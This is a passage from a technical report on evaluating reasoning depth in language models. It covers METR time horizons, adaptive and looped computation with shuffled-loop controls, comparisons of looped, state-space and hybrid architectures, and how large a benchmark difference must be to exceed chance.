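A likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and error when a program can check the answer, as it can in much of coding and math. This is harder for choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to show. The doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how quickly models are improving at work that a program can't check.

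### How reliable are the horizons?

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different ways of treating human working times. The horizons changed a lot, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

METR averages only the successful human attempts. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after five, METR records two hours, although a typical person might need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The people METR timed may also have been unusually fast or slow. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

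Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. An error that grew with task length would change it, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Tasks that take humans longer also aren't always harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-6 Astra's jump to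 30.9 minutes without written reasoning falls almost entirely within the easier range. But Astra was tested on competition math, so Fithian's result may not apply.

Predictions of future horizons are even less reliable. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four different curves to METR's earlier data. The curves fit that data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The same analysis estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

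Work inside AI companies may also be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general capability score, and 80% horizons are the less reliable kind, so the true gap could be very different. Still, a gap in that direction isn't surprising, because real work often has unclear goals and no automatic check.

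### Many short tasks in a row

Even a perfectly accurate time horizon wouldn't measure reasoning depth. A school math test with a hundred questions might take a child 50 minutes, but Cotra points out that it is really a hundred 30-second tasks. Someone who can do one question can do them all, given enough patience.

Cotra suspects that many large software projects are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people nearly always divide work that would take one person several years. If all long projects were made up of these shorter tasks, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do a project of any size by splitting it up. She doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a project well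 requires understanding the whole and might itself take several weeks.

One of her colleagues suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person, which is close to the definition of reasoning depth. Suppose a project has ten independent parts that take four days each, followed by two days to put them together. One person needs 42 days, but ten people need six, because the longest chain of dependent work is four days plus two. A bug hunt in which every experiment depends on the last might take 42 days no matter how many people work on it. The two tasks are equally long on METR's scale, though the bug hunt's chain is seven times as long.

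The time a team takes still wouldn't show how many reasoning steps a task requires. Six days of dependent work might include a day of waiting for a program to run, or an afternoon of reading documentation that a model can read in seconds. Test designers would have to record which pieces of work depend on which, as *ProgramDistill* did with its chains of up to eight repairs. They could then compare tasks that take people equally long but have chains of different lengths, and see whether models fail more often on the longer chains.

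## How can a test show that computation adapts to difficulty?

A test with chains of different lengths can also show whether a model does more computation on the longer ones. The most direct check is to record how much computation the model used on each item, shuffle those amounts among the items, and run the test again with the shuffled amounts. If the score doesn't change, the way the model distributed its computation wasn't helping. So far, the gains from matching computation to difficulty look large on generated arithmetic and small on ordinary text and mixed questions.

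### How a model can vary its computation

Adaptive computation means spending more loops, layers or tokens on some inputs than on others. It has four main forms:

- Learned halting adds a small layer that gives, after every loop, the probability that the model should stop there. The looping ends when the running total of these probabilities passes a threshold, such as 90%.
- Early exit uses signs that the model produces anyway. It might stop when the top answer is far ahead of the others, or when the last loop hardly changed the predictions.
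- Routing sends different tokens through different numbers of loops. Le and colleagues describe a version in which, during training, a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens go on to the next loop. This moves computation between tokens but doesn't add any for a harder text.
- Reasoning models can write a longer chain of thought.

Alex Graves introduced learned halting for recurrent networks in 2016, and the Universal Transformer brought it to looped transformers two years later.

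### Who chooses the number of loops?

A model reasons adaptively only if it gives more computation to the items that need it. People can easily mistake two other results for this, a higher average score with more loops and the largest gains from those loops on harder items. In both cases, the researchers set the number of loops, and it is the same for every item.

Results from Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, show why a commonsense test can't settle whether computation adapts to difficulty. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) designed Huginn to run its middle four layers as many times as the user chooses (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*). Le and colleagues report that its accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, was 58.54% with 8 loops, 64.67% with 16 and 65.21% with 32. More loops clearly helped, but the gain after 16 was small. Nobody knows how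 many steps a HellaSwag item takes, so these results have more than one explanation. Perhaps about 6% of the items need between 9 and 16 loops. Or perhaps every extra loop makes Huginn slightly better at predicting text, which is enough to correct answers that were narrowly wrong, however many steps those items take.

Comparing different tests doesn't help much either. Going from 1 loop to 32 raised Huginn's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 0% to 42%. It also raised the score on SciQ, which Geiping and colleagues describe as straightforward recall of science facts, from 47% to 94%. Huginn was trained with about 32 loops on average, so its output layers were rarely trained on the result of a single loop, and it does badly on almost everything when it stops after one. One control in *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) addresses this problem by keeping the total number of block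 applications the same and reducing only how many of them are distinct.

Items that researchers have sorted by difficulty are more useful. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *LEV*, built looped models that choose from a list of options, and tested them on 231 items labeled easy, standard or hard. With four loops instead of one, their 2.6-billion-parameter model correctly answered a net 19 more of the 111 hard items and 10 more of the 72 standard ones. It gained almost nothing on the easy items, but it already got nearly all of those right with one loop.

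### Five loops each, or two and eight

An invented test shows what a shuffled control adds. Suppose half the items need 2 loops, the other half need 8, and extra loops do no harm. Here are four ways to spend an average of 5 loops per item:

| Loops | Easy items solved | Hard items solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for every item | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 for easy items, 8 for hard ones | 100% | 100% | 100% |
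| 2 or 8 at random | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 for easy items, 7 for hard ones | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Easy items need 2 loops and hard items need 8. Allocating loops correctly scores 50 points higher than giving every item 5, but only half of that gain comes from matching loops to difficulty. A random mix of 2 and 8 already gains 25 points over a fixed 5, because some of the hard items get the 8 loops they need. Only the shuffled control separates this gain from the 25 points that matching adds.

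Reporting that a model used more loops on harder items isn't enough, as the last row shows. The model's loop counts follow difficulty perfectly, but 7 loops are still too few for the harder items, so it solves no more than it would with a fixed 5. Shuffling its counts would leave the score at 50%.

### Results from real models

*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) ran the shuffled control on text prediction. Its 140-million-parameter model could loop eight times but stopped after about three on average. Shuffling the model's loop counts among the tokens raised its loss from 1.2202 to 1.2285 bits per byte.

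The model had beaten a similar one with a fixed number of loops by about 0.02 bits, so allocation accounted for about two-fifths of its lead. Most of the rest of the lead disappeared when the researchers trained the fixed-loop model to work better with few loops. The effect of allocation is real but small, about 3% of the difference in loss between their 140-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models. This effect also isn't direct evidence about reasoning, because a token can be hard to predict without requiring many steps.

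Song and colleagues added a small classifier that decides after each loop whether to continue. It used an average of 1.2 loops on easy items, 2.4 on standard ones and 3.0 on hard ones, although it was not given these labels. Accuracy barely improved, even though this pattern looks like adaptive reasoning. On new questions, the 2.6-billion-parameter model was only 0.1 points more accurate with the classifier than with a fixed mix that used the same compute and gave some questions one more loop than others regardless of difficulty. That difference is well within the margin of error.

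Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.9 points higher than the fixed mix. It uses at most two loops, so its fixed mix amounts to a random shuffle of one-loop and two-loop assignments. The 0.9-point gain therefore estimates how much the model's allocation of loops helped.

With more than two possible loop counts, a fixed mix and a shuffle can give very different baselines. The 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 63.2%, 71.0%, 75.3% and 76.2% on the 231 items when run with one, two, three and four loops. Giving a random half of the items one loop and the rest four would yield about 69.7%. Giving half of them two loops and the rest three would use the same total number of loops and yield about 73.2%. A stopping rule could therefore beat a shuffle of its own loop counts and still do worse than giving every item nearly the same number of loops. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent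 Transformers* (2026) calls uniform depth the baseline that every adaptive method must beat. A convincing test needs both controls.

One reason for the small gains is that the models' confidence was a poor guide to which wrong answers more loops would correct. Confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right. But in pairs of wrong answers where more loops would correct only one, using confidence to pick that one worked just 46% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

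Stopping rules did much better on generated arithmetic. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small models on expressions with up to ten operations, all modulo 23. Their best models needed an average of about 1.55 loops to reach 99% accuracy when a simple rule stopped them once the top answer was far enough ahead, compared with about 3.5 loops when every item got the same number.

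They don't report a shuffled control, which would assign the same loop counts to items at random, but their numbers are nearly enough to replace one. Every item gets at least one loop, so an average of 1.55 means that at least 45% of items got exactly one. Giving every item one loop produced less than 95% accuracy, so the shuffled control would have scored below 98% even if all the other items were right. The rule must have been sending extra loops to items that needed them, though the number of operations in an expression can exceed its depth.

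### Right at some loop count

Oracle accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right at one or more of the loop counts tested, even if its stopping rule selects a count that gives a wrong answer. The gap between oracle accuracy and the model's actual accuracy is how much a perfect stopping rule could add.

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, measured both on sequences of 20 to 60 symbols, after training on shorter ones. In Unique Set, the model has to list each symbol once, in order of first appearance. In Copy, it repeats the whole sequence. The table shows some of their results, in percent:

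| Task | Loops during training | Right at some loop count | Right at the loop count used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Set | Always 20 | 66.1 | 24.4 |
| Unique Set | Learned by the model | 82.8 | 77.5 |
| Copy | Same as input length | 68.7 | 43.8 |
| Copy | Random, within five of input length | 55.9 | 54.4 |
| Copy | Learned by the model | 43.2 | 41.3 |

On Unique Set, the model trained with 20 loops often produced the right answer at a loop count other than the one used, so a better stopping rule would have helped it a lot. On Copy, the model with learned stopping missed very few of the right answers it produced, but it didn't produce many, and no stopping rule could increase that number.

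A small gap doesn't prove that a model adapts. In the invented test, a model that always ran 8 loops would have no gap, even though it treated every item the same. Reports of oracle accuracy therefore have to include the number of loops used.

Luck can also inflate oracle accuracy on multiple-choice tests. If a model guessed independently among four options after each of eight loops, it would be right at least once on 90% of items. Real models don't make a fresh guess after every loop, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes oracle scores on HellaSwag hard to interpret. Kuo and colleagues largely avoided the problem by requiring the whole output sequence to be right.

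### Checking that the model stopped

A looped model with a reported exit after two loops may still have run more. The released Ouro models have four loops and a learned halting layer. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, inspected Ouro's released code and found that the model runs all four loops for every token. The exit threshold only selects which loop's output to return.

The average number of loops that a halting layer predicts can also be far from the number the model runs. Suppose the layer gives a 50% chance of stopping after loop 1, 30% after loop 2 and 20% after loop 8. The average is 2.7 loops. But the total chance of having stopped stays at 80% from loop 2 until loop 8, so a model that stops only when this total reaches 90% runs all eight loops. Wu and colleagues found that one type of halting layer predicted an average of 3.6 to 3.8 loops, while the tokens ran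 for 7.6 to 7.9 loops out of 8.

Setting the threshold is another source of error. Pagadala compared Ouro's halting layer with a separately trained stopping rule, choosing thresholds that lowered accuracy on development data by at most one percentage point. Ouro's layer saved more loops. When he also required statistical evidence that the loss was no more than one point, the separately trained rule saved more on the same models and test questions.

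Average loop counts for whole benchmarks are also unreliable evidence of adaptation. In Popescu and colleagues' tests, the smaller Ouro model's halting layer stopped after an average of 2.72 loops on ARC-Easy and 2.65 on ARC-Challenge. Each benchmark had its own threshold and a different number of worked examples in the prompt, so these averages don't establish that the layer uses more loops on easier questions.

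### How answers change from loop to loop

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined the internals of eight looped models as they wrote answers. In six of them, the top prediction for 76–89% of tokens was already final after the first loop. Huginn was slower, with 33% of top predictions final after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

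The top prediction changed about as often on hard problems as on easy ones, with a difference of less than 0.08 changes per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition math. This is evidence against adaptation within a single token, but the models could still adapt by writing more tokens. If a model splits a hard problem into small written steps, each token may be as easy to predict as in a simple problem. On plain arithmetic, Huginn did change its predictions more often as the numbers got longer.

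Extra loops sometimes made performance worse. Ouro's base models predicted the prompt best after three or four loops, and running six loops lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 60.5% to 58.0%. A stopping rule that always runs more loops on hard items could therefore make some answers worse.

Waiting for predictions to stop changing can also waste loops. Suppose option A leads option B by 5 points to 3, and the next loop makes it 8 to 5. The scores have changed a lot, but A is further ahead. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, found many such changes in Huginn and Ouro. They also stress that matching the model's final answer doesn't make a prediction correct. For example, a model can settle on a wrong answer in the first loop.

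Geiping and colleagues' results also suggest that settling time is a poor measure of reasoning depth. When Huginn stopped looping on each token once its predictions had almost settled, it used about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high school math. The math questions probably need longer chains of reasoning, but the model may stay uncertain for longer on the moral ones.

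### When to train for different depths

Whether a model can stop early without losing accuracy depends on whether training has given its early loops good answers. Popescu and colleagues' learned halting layers stopped later on harder expressions, but models with these layers needed more loops to reach 95% accuracy than the simple stopping rule did, and most never reached 98%. The halting layer also set how much each loop counted during training, which seems to have made the early loops' answers worse. When the researchers froze a model that already had good early answers and trained a new halting layer on it, the new layer worked well.

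Kuo and colleagues also found that varying the number of loops during training made results more consistent between runs. On binary addition, letting the number of loops differ from the input length by up to five reduced the variation between runs from 9.9 points to 5.9, and learned stopping reduced it to 2.7.

Models may need varied loop counts only late in training. Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, trained models of about one billion parameters with four loops for the first 67% or 80% of training, then with a random number from 1 to 16. This used 31–37% less computation than training with random loop counts throughout, and the final loss was within 0.8% of that method's. The resulting models work at many depths, but someone still has to choose the depth. Piterbarg and colleagues gave every item the same number of loops in each test, so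 their result doesn't show that computation adapts to difficulty.

### Does longer written reasoning track difficulty?

Written reasoning gets longer for many reasons besides depth. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning puzzles, for example, random names alone made Gemini 3.1 Pro write much more.

"The Illusion of Thinking", the Apple paper behind the Tower of Hanoi dispute, found that reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew larger and harder, then less as accuracy collapsed, even though they had tokens left. On easy puzzles, the models often found the right solution early and went on to explore wrong ones. This overthinking takes extra time and can lower accuracy if the model abandons a correct answer.

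*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared full reasoning with an oracle that picked the best stopping point for each problem. Across five models and three types of task, the oracle was more accurate than full reasoning and used fewer tokens, so the models must sometimes have had the right answer and then lost it. But the oracle also benefits from lucky guesses, and none of the practical stopping methods was best across all the models and tasks.

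A shuffled control would also work here. Researchers could record how many tokens a model wrote on each problem, reassign those numbers at random as limits, and make the model answer when it reached its limit. Problems with limits above the model's original token count would be awkward, because the model would have to keep writing after it had finished. A simpler check for overthinking is to use easy problems that the model can answer without written reasoning, since any reasoning it writes for them can't improve its score.

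## How does the choice of test change which architecture wins?

A looped transformer can do worse than an ordinary one on perplexity and factual recall but better on school math, and changing the baseline can reverse the result. In the best-known comparison, much of the apparent gain in reasoning comes from questions that need at most one step.

### One looped model, two baselines

A model that runs through its 12 layers twice stores as many layers as an ordinary 12-layer model but does about as much calculation per token as an ordinary 24-layer one. Comparing it with the 12-layer model (matched parameters) tests whether running the same layers again helps, while comparing it with the 24-layer model (matched compute) tests whether repeated layers can replace distinct ones.

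Saunshi and colleagues trained all three models on the same 250 billion tokens. The 24-layer model has roughly a billion parameters. Apart from perplexity, the scores are average percentages:

| Test | 12 layers | 12 layers, run twice | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.40 |
| Facts from memory | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 26.9 | 30.8 | 33.9 |
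| School math problems | 26.7 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Variable assignments | 35.7 | 51.2 | 47.5 |

The looped model beats the 12-layer model on every test. Compared with the 24-layer model, it does better on math and variable assignments and worse on everything else. However, training the looped model took about twice as much compute as training the 12-layer model, and a developer could instead use the extra compute to train the 12-layer model on twice as many tokens. Neither comparison includes that option.

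### Puzzles with little to memorize

Looping costs almost nothing on generated puzzles, where a model has few facts to store. Saunshi and colleagues trained small models on three kinds, with no written steps:

| Puzzle | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Ordinary model of equal effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100.0% |
| Chains of 32 hops (p-hop) | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% |
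| Math problems from a graph (iGSM) | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% |

A single layer with enough loops does about as well as a stack of 6 to 12 distinct layers. For addition, the researchers reported the best of three training runs because they wanted to know what each design could learn, so the scores don't show how reliably each design learns.

### Does the looped language model reason better?

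To compare kinds of test, Saunshi and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the small and the large ordinary model looping closes:

share of gap closed = (looped − small) / (large − small)

For 12 layers run twice, they report 34% for perplexity, 37% for facts from memory, 56% for questions about a supplied text and 282% for math. They conclude that looping favors reasoning over memorization.

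The 282% is much less impressive than it looks because the formula divides by the 24-layer model's lead over the 12-layer one in math, which was only 2.6 points. If the 24-layer model had scored one point higher, the share would have been about 210%. One point lower would have made it about 475%.

The plain differences are easier to interpret. The researchers also trained looped models with fewer distinct layers and more loops, always with 24 layer applications in total. The table gives their math scores relative to the 24-layer model, and splits the variable-assignment test into questions whose answer is in the prompt (no link) and questions like the one-link example at the start of this report:

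| Model | Math, difference in points | No link (%) | One link (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ordinary layers | – | 72 | 23 |
| 12 layers, 2 loops | +5.0 | 80 | 22 |
| 8 layers, 3 loops | −0.9 | 88 | 23 |
| 6 layers, 4 loops | +0.5 | 89 | 23 |
| 4 layers, 6 loops | −4.5 | 89 | 25 |

In math, only one of the four looped models is clearly ahead of the 24-layer model. On variable assignments, all four have a higher average than the 24-layer model, but nearly all of that lead comes from questions with no link to follow, such as asking for b when the prompt contains "b=2". When the looped models have to go from d to b first, they do about as well as the 24-layer model.

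The math gains have the same weakness. On problems that take a single operation, a 12-layer model run twice scored 50.2%, compared with 40.2% for the 24-layer model. On MultiArith, whose problems take more than one operation, the scores were 2.0% and 2.7%, and none of the looped models got above 2.3%. These scores are too low to show whether looping helps with multi-step problems. Tests with longer chains, such as the liar puzzles used for SanSi, are much better evidence that it does.

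It also matters which layers repeat. In another version, the first four and last four layers ran once and the middle four ran four times, so the model again had 12 distinct layers and 24 layer applications. Recall of facts rose from 9.3% to 11.0%, almost level with the 24-layer model, but math fell from 34.3% to 28.3%. This rearrangement removed the math advantage and most of the memory disadvantage without changing the number of parameters or the amount of compute.

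Saunshi and colleagues also compare models at equal perplexity. They tested each model repeatedly during training and plotted its scores against its perplexity at the time. At the same perplexity, looped and ordinary models recalled facts about equally well, but the looped models did better on math and on questions about supplied texts. This is good evidence that looping improves something perplexity doesn't measure. It doesn't establish that looped models are better at following chains, because the improvement comes mainly from math problems, most of which take only one step.

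They then tried to get the benefit without giving up parameters, by training a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed its blocks of layers to resemble each other. With a strong penalty on blocks of four layers, perplexity hardly changed (7.38), while the math score rose to 36.4% and the variable-assignment score to 57.2%. With blocks of six, accuracy on one-link questions reached 30%, the highest of any model. But a weaker penalty lowered the variable-assignment score to 42.5%, five points below the ordinary model, at almost the same perplexity. A weak penalty may do harm, or the score may vary by several points between training runs. If it does vary that much, the 3.7-point lead of 12 layers run twice is little evidence of a real advantage.

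### Larger and later looped models

Looping has since closed much of the gap on harder math tests, though looped models usually don't overtake a matched-compute model. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained two looped models on 336 billion tokens, each with 28 distinct layers and 112 layer applications. One ran the whole stack four times, while the other ran the middle 12 layers eight times and the eight layers on each side once.

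| Test | 28 layers | Whole stack looped | Middle looped | 112 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| HellaSwag | 41.7 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 31.0 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 40.9 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |

The ordinary 112-layer model won all ten tests in the study, including these five. But the model with the looped middle closed 94% of the gap on GSM8K and only 25% on TriviaQA. These gaps are 35 and 14 points, large enough to avoid the problem with the 282% figure. The results support a weaker version of the earlier conclusion: repeated layers replace distinct ones better in math than in factual recall. Looping only the middle helped math here, although it hurt math in the earlier experiment.

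Looping did better in mixture-of-experts models. Huang and colleagues found that, at equal compute, a looped model with a quarter as many stored parameters as a 112-layer model beat it on DROP and GSM8K and matched it on MATH500.

In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for the missing parameters. They started with a 12-layer model with 200 million parameters and let each layer repeat up to three times. They then added memory banks, which are sets of learned entries that the layers can look up. The banks add about 10 million parameters and don't change after training.

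| Model | Commonsense accuracy (%) | Math loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary layers | 47.7 | 2.163 |
| 12 looped layers | 50.1 | 1.687 |
| Looped with memory, three versions | 47.2, 48.1, 51.1 | 1.619, 1.662, 1.616 |
| 36 ordinary layers | 52.3 | 1.801 |

Looping clearly improved the math measure, even compared with the 36-layer model. But that measure, bits per byte, reflects how well a model predicts the text of the official answer, so a model could improve by getting better at mathematical notation without solving more problems. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can claim about reasoning.

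The paper also concludes that memory helps recover commonsense performance. Only one of the three versions with memory was more accurate than the plain looped model, though, and the three differ only in how open the connection to memory was when training began. Every accuracy in the study is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per test. The standard error of an eight-test average would then be about 1.5 points, more than the best version's one-point gain. Prediction loss on the commonsense answers is less noisy, and it is slightly lower with memory (0.794 to 0.810 bits per byte, against 0.813 for looping alone).

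Looping has also worked in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated only two early layers of a 14-layer model trained on school math. With 16 loops, it scored up to 8.5 points higher on GSM8K than an ordinary 14-layer model and 3.4 points higher than a 21-layer one. They trained the looped model for fewer steps to match total training compute, so extra training compute doesn't explain the gains. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of a difference between two models could be as high as 1.9 points. This makes the gain over the 14-layer model convincing, but the gain over the 21-layer model less certain.

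### What the comparisons hold fixed

"Matched compute" can mean different things in different studies. In an example from Le and colleagues, a looped model and an ordinary one trained on the same tokens. The ordinary model's test-time compute matched that of three loops, but the looped model had trained with four, so their training compute was unequal.

Two studies of looped models, which reuse layers, seem to conflict. One added loops while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and trained on fewer tokens to keep compute equal. Some of its looped models had lower loss. The other replaced distinct layers with repeated ones at a fixed effective depth, and loss rose. Both results can be right, because the first study tested how best to use a given number of parameters, while the second tested how much additional parameters help at a given depth.

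The second study also estimated how much a repeated layer is worth. Its authors trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops and fitted a formula for the effective number of parameters:

effective parameters = (parameters that run once) + R^0.46 · (parameters that repeat)

R is the number of loops. The exponent would be 1 if repeated layers were as good as new ones and 0 if they were useless. With an exponent of 0.46, four loops make the repeated layers equivalent to layers with about 1.9 times as many parameters. The estimate predicts loss, so it doesn't measure how much loops help with reasoning.

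Mixture-of-Recursions, by Sangmin Bae and colleagues, shows how much the choice of what to match can matter. It sends only some tokens through the shared layers a second time, which saves compute for additional training. Le and colleagues report these results, with accuracy averaged over six benchmark columns that include HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training tokens (billions) | Relative compute | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
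|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 315 | 20 | 100 | 2.7824 | 42.3 |
| Every token loops twice | 167 | 20 | 100 | 2.8079 | 42.6 |
| Some tokens loop, equal tokens | 167 | 20 | 75 | 2.7749 | 42.9 |
| Some tokens loop, equal compute | 167 | 27 | 100 | 2.7511 | 43.1 |

Looping every token gives worse loss than the ordinary model but better accuracy. Looping only some tokens improves both, whether the models are compared at equal tokens or equal compute. But this version also changes which earlier tokens a token can attend to on its second pass, so the improvement can't be attributed to looping alone. The accuracy differences are all below one point, and Le and colleagues warn that several differences in their survey are small compared with possible variation between training runs.

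### When one yes/no test moves the average

An average over several tests can hide that a single test decides the ranking. In two studies of looped models, that test is BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

*CHASE* (Yu, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studies looped state-space models, which run the same layers several times. State-space models, such as Mamba, read text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. On arithmetic expressions with 24 operations, four Mamba layers run six times scored 99.4%, compared with 37.5% for 24 distinct layers. In language modeling, the looped models had worse perplexity than 24 distinct layers but "remained competitive" on the average of seven tests, including BoolQ, HellaSwag and ARC.

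We can't conclude much from that average, because the models scored between 35% and 39% and pure guessing would give 35.7%. Two of them scored 62.17% and 37.83% on BoolQ, which add up to exactly 100%, as you would expect if one model answered "yes" to every question and the other answered "no". A model that guessed on the other six tests would average 37.5% if it always said "yes" to BoolQ and 34.0% if it always said "no", and that range covers most of the differences between architectures.

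A hybrid of Mamba and attention layers with 140 million parameters had lower perplexity than pure Mamba (15.27 against 15.80), but its average test score was 2.7 points lower. BoolQ accounts for 2.5 of those points. Even on ARC-Easy, accuracy was only around 26%, while Frey and colleagues' models of similar size scored about 60% or more. The low scores may therefore be partly due to the prompts or the scoring.

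BoolQ also accounts for most of the commonsense and reading gain that Lee and colleagues report for looped diffusion models. The average across nine tests rose from 40.0% to 41.4%, while the BoolQ score rose from 46.6% to 57.4%. Without BoolQ, the average gain is about 0.3 points. Both BoolQ scores are below the 62% that a model would get by always answering "yes".

### State-space models against attention

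State-space models and transformers can score alike on commonsense tests while differing greatly in how well they recall the prompt. Attention keeps a separate record of each token, so a transformer's memory grows with the text, while a state-space model has to fit the whole text into a fixed-size summary. A list of 1,000 random seven-digit phone numbers contains about 23,000 bits of information, and a long enough list will exceed what any fixed-size summary can hold. A HellaSwag question is only a few lines long, so it hardly tests this limit.

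Simran Arora and colleagues reported in 2023 that 82% of the perplexity gap between attention models and a group of attention-free models came from differences in how well they recalled information from earlier in the text. In 2024, Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved that a fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy, and found that pretrained transformers were far better than state-space models at copying and retrieving from the prompt.

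Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared models with 8 billion parameters the same year. Pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many standard tests but did worse on copying tasks, such as finding a number in a phone book. A hybrid with attention in 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

Hybrids have since become common. Yu and colleagues cite Nemotron 3, which combines Mamba, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. Their small hybrids had lower perplexity than pure Mamba at both sizes they trained, but scores on the seven tests they used were too close to chance to show what the attention layers contributed. A fair comparison of current hybrids needs copying and retrieval tests at several prompt lengths, because a summary large enough to hold 1,000 phone numbers may be too small for 100,000.

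Even a puzzle can understate this difference if its settings are too easy. In the p-hop task, Yu and colleagues found that a single Mamba layer run six times scored 99.5% on 16-hop chains. Their strings contained only four different letters, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with Sanford and colleagues' proof that recurrent networks of a reasonable size can't solve the task. As it reads, a recurrent network can keep a list for each letter of the 16 letters a chain would visit if it started just after that letter's most recent appearance. Four lists of 16 letters, at two bits per letter, take 128 bits. With 1,000 different letters, the lists would take about 160,000 bits. A test with four letters is therefore very weak evidence of whether a state-space model has enough memory for long chains in varied text.

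### How large does a difference have to be?

Part of any test score is luck in which questions the test contains. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is

standard error = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

At 60% accuracy on HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points. If two models took separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.7 points, so the difference would have to be roughly 1.4 points to be distinguishable from chance.

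Because both models answer the same questions, a paired test can do better. Count the questions that only model A gets right, and those that only model B gets right. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help to decide between them. The difference, measured in standard errors, is then approximately

z = (only A right − only B right) / √( only A right + only B right )

Suppose A scores 0.5 points higher, which is about 50 questions. If exactly one of the models is right on 1,000 questions, z is 50/√1,000, or about 1.6, and the lead could easily be luck. If that happens on only 400 questions, z is 2.5, which is fairly good evidence that A is better. The accuracy scores are the same in both cases, so researchers need the answers to individual questions to tell them apart.

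Smaller tests are much less precise. Le and colleagues report that running each layer twice in a row raised a 125-million-parameter model's HellaSwag score by 0.6 points and lowered its WinoGrande score by 1.0. They take this as evidence that the benefit of looping depends on the task. But WinoGrande's usual validation set has only 1,267 questions. If the two models gave different answers to a tenth of them, a one-point drop would be about 1.1 standard errors. A larger model's scores changed in the same directions, which makes the pattern a little more believable.

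A paired test compares two trained models, and the question is usually about two architectures. Training the same design again, with different random starting weights, gives a slightly different score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and researchers train each design k times, the standard error of the difference from this source alone is

standard error = s · √(2/k)

If the standard deviation between training runs of the same design, s, is 0.5 points, the difference between two designs trained once each has a standard error of 0.7 points, however many questions the test has. Detecting a true difference of half a point at two standard errors would take eight runs of each design. Few groups can afford this with large models, but they can often estimate s by repeating the runs at a smaller size.

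Saunshi and colleagues report no repeated runs for their language models, so it is unclear how much of the five-point math lead would survive retraining. Huang and colleagues gained 12 points on MATH500 by looping only the middle layers. That result is harder to attribute to luck, and they found gains on that test at all four training lengths they tried. In the comparison with Mixture-of-Recursions, the 0.3-point gain from looping every token is too small to favor either design.

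## When does a puzzle score reflect the setup and not the architecture?

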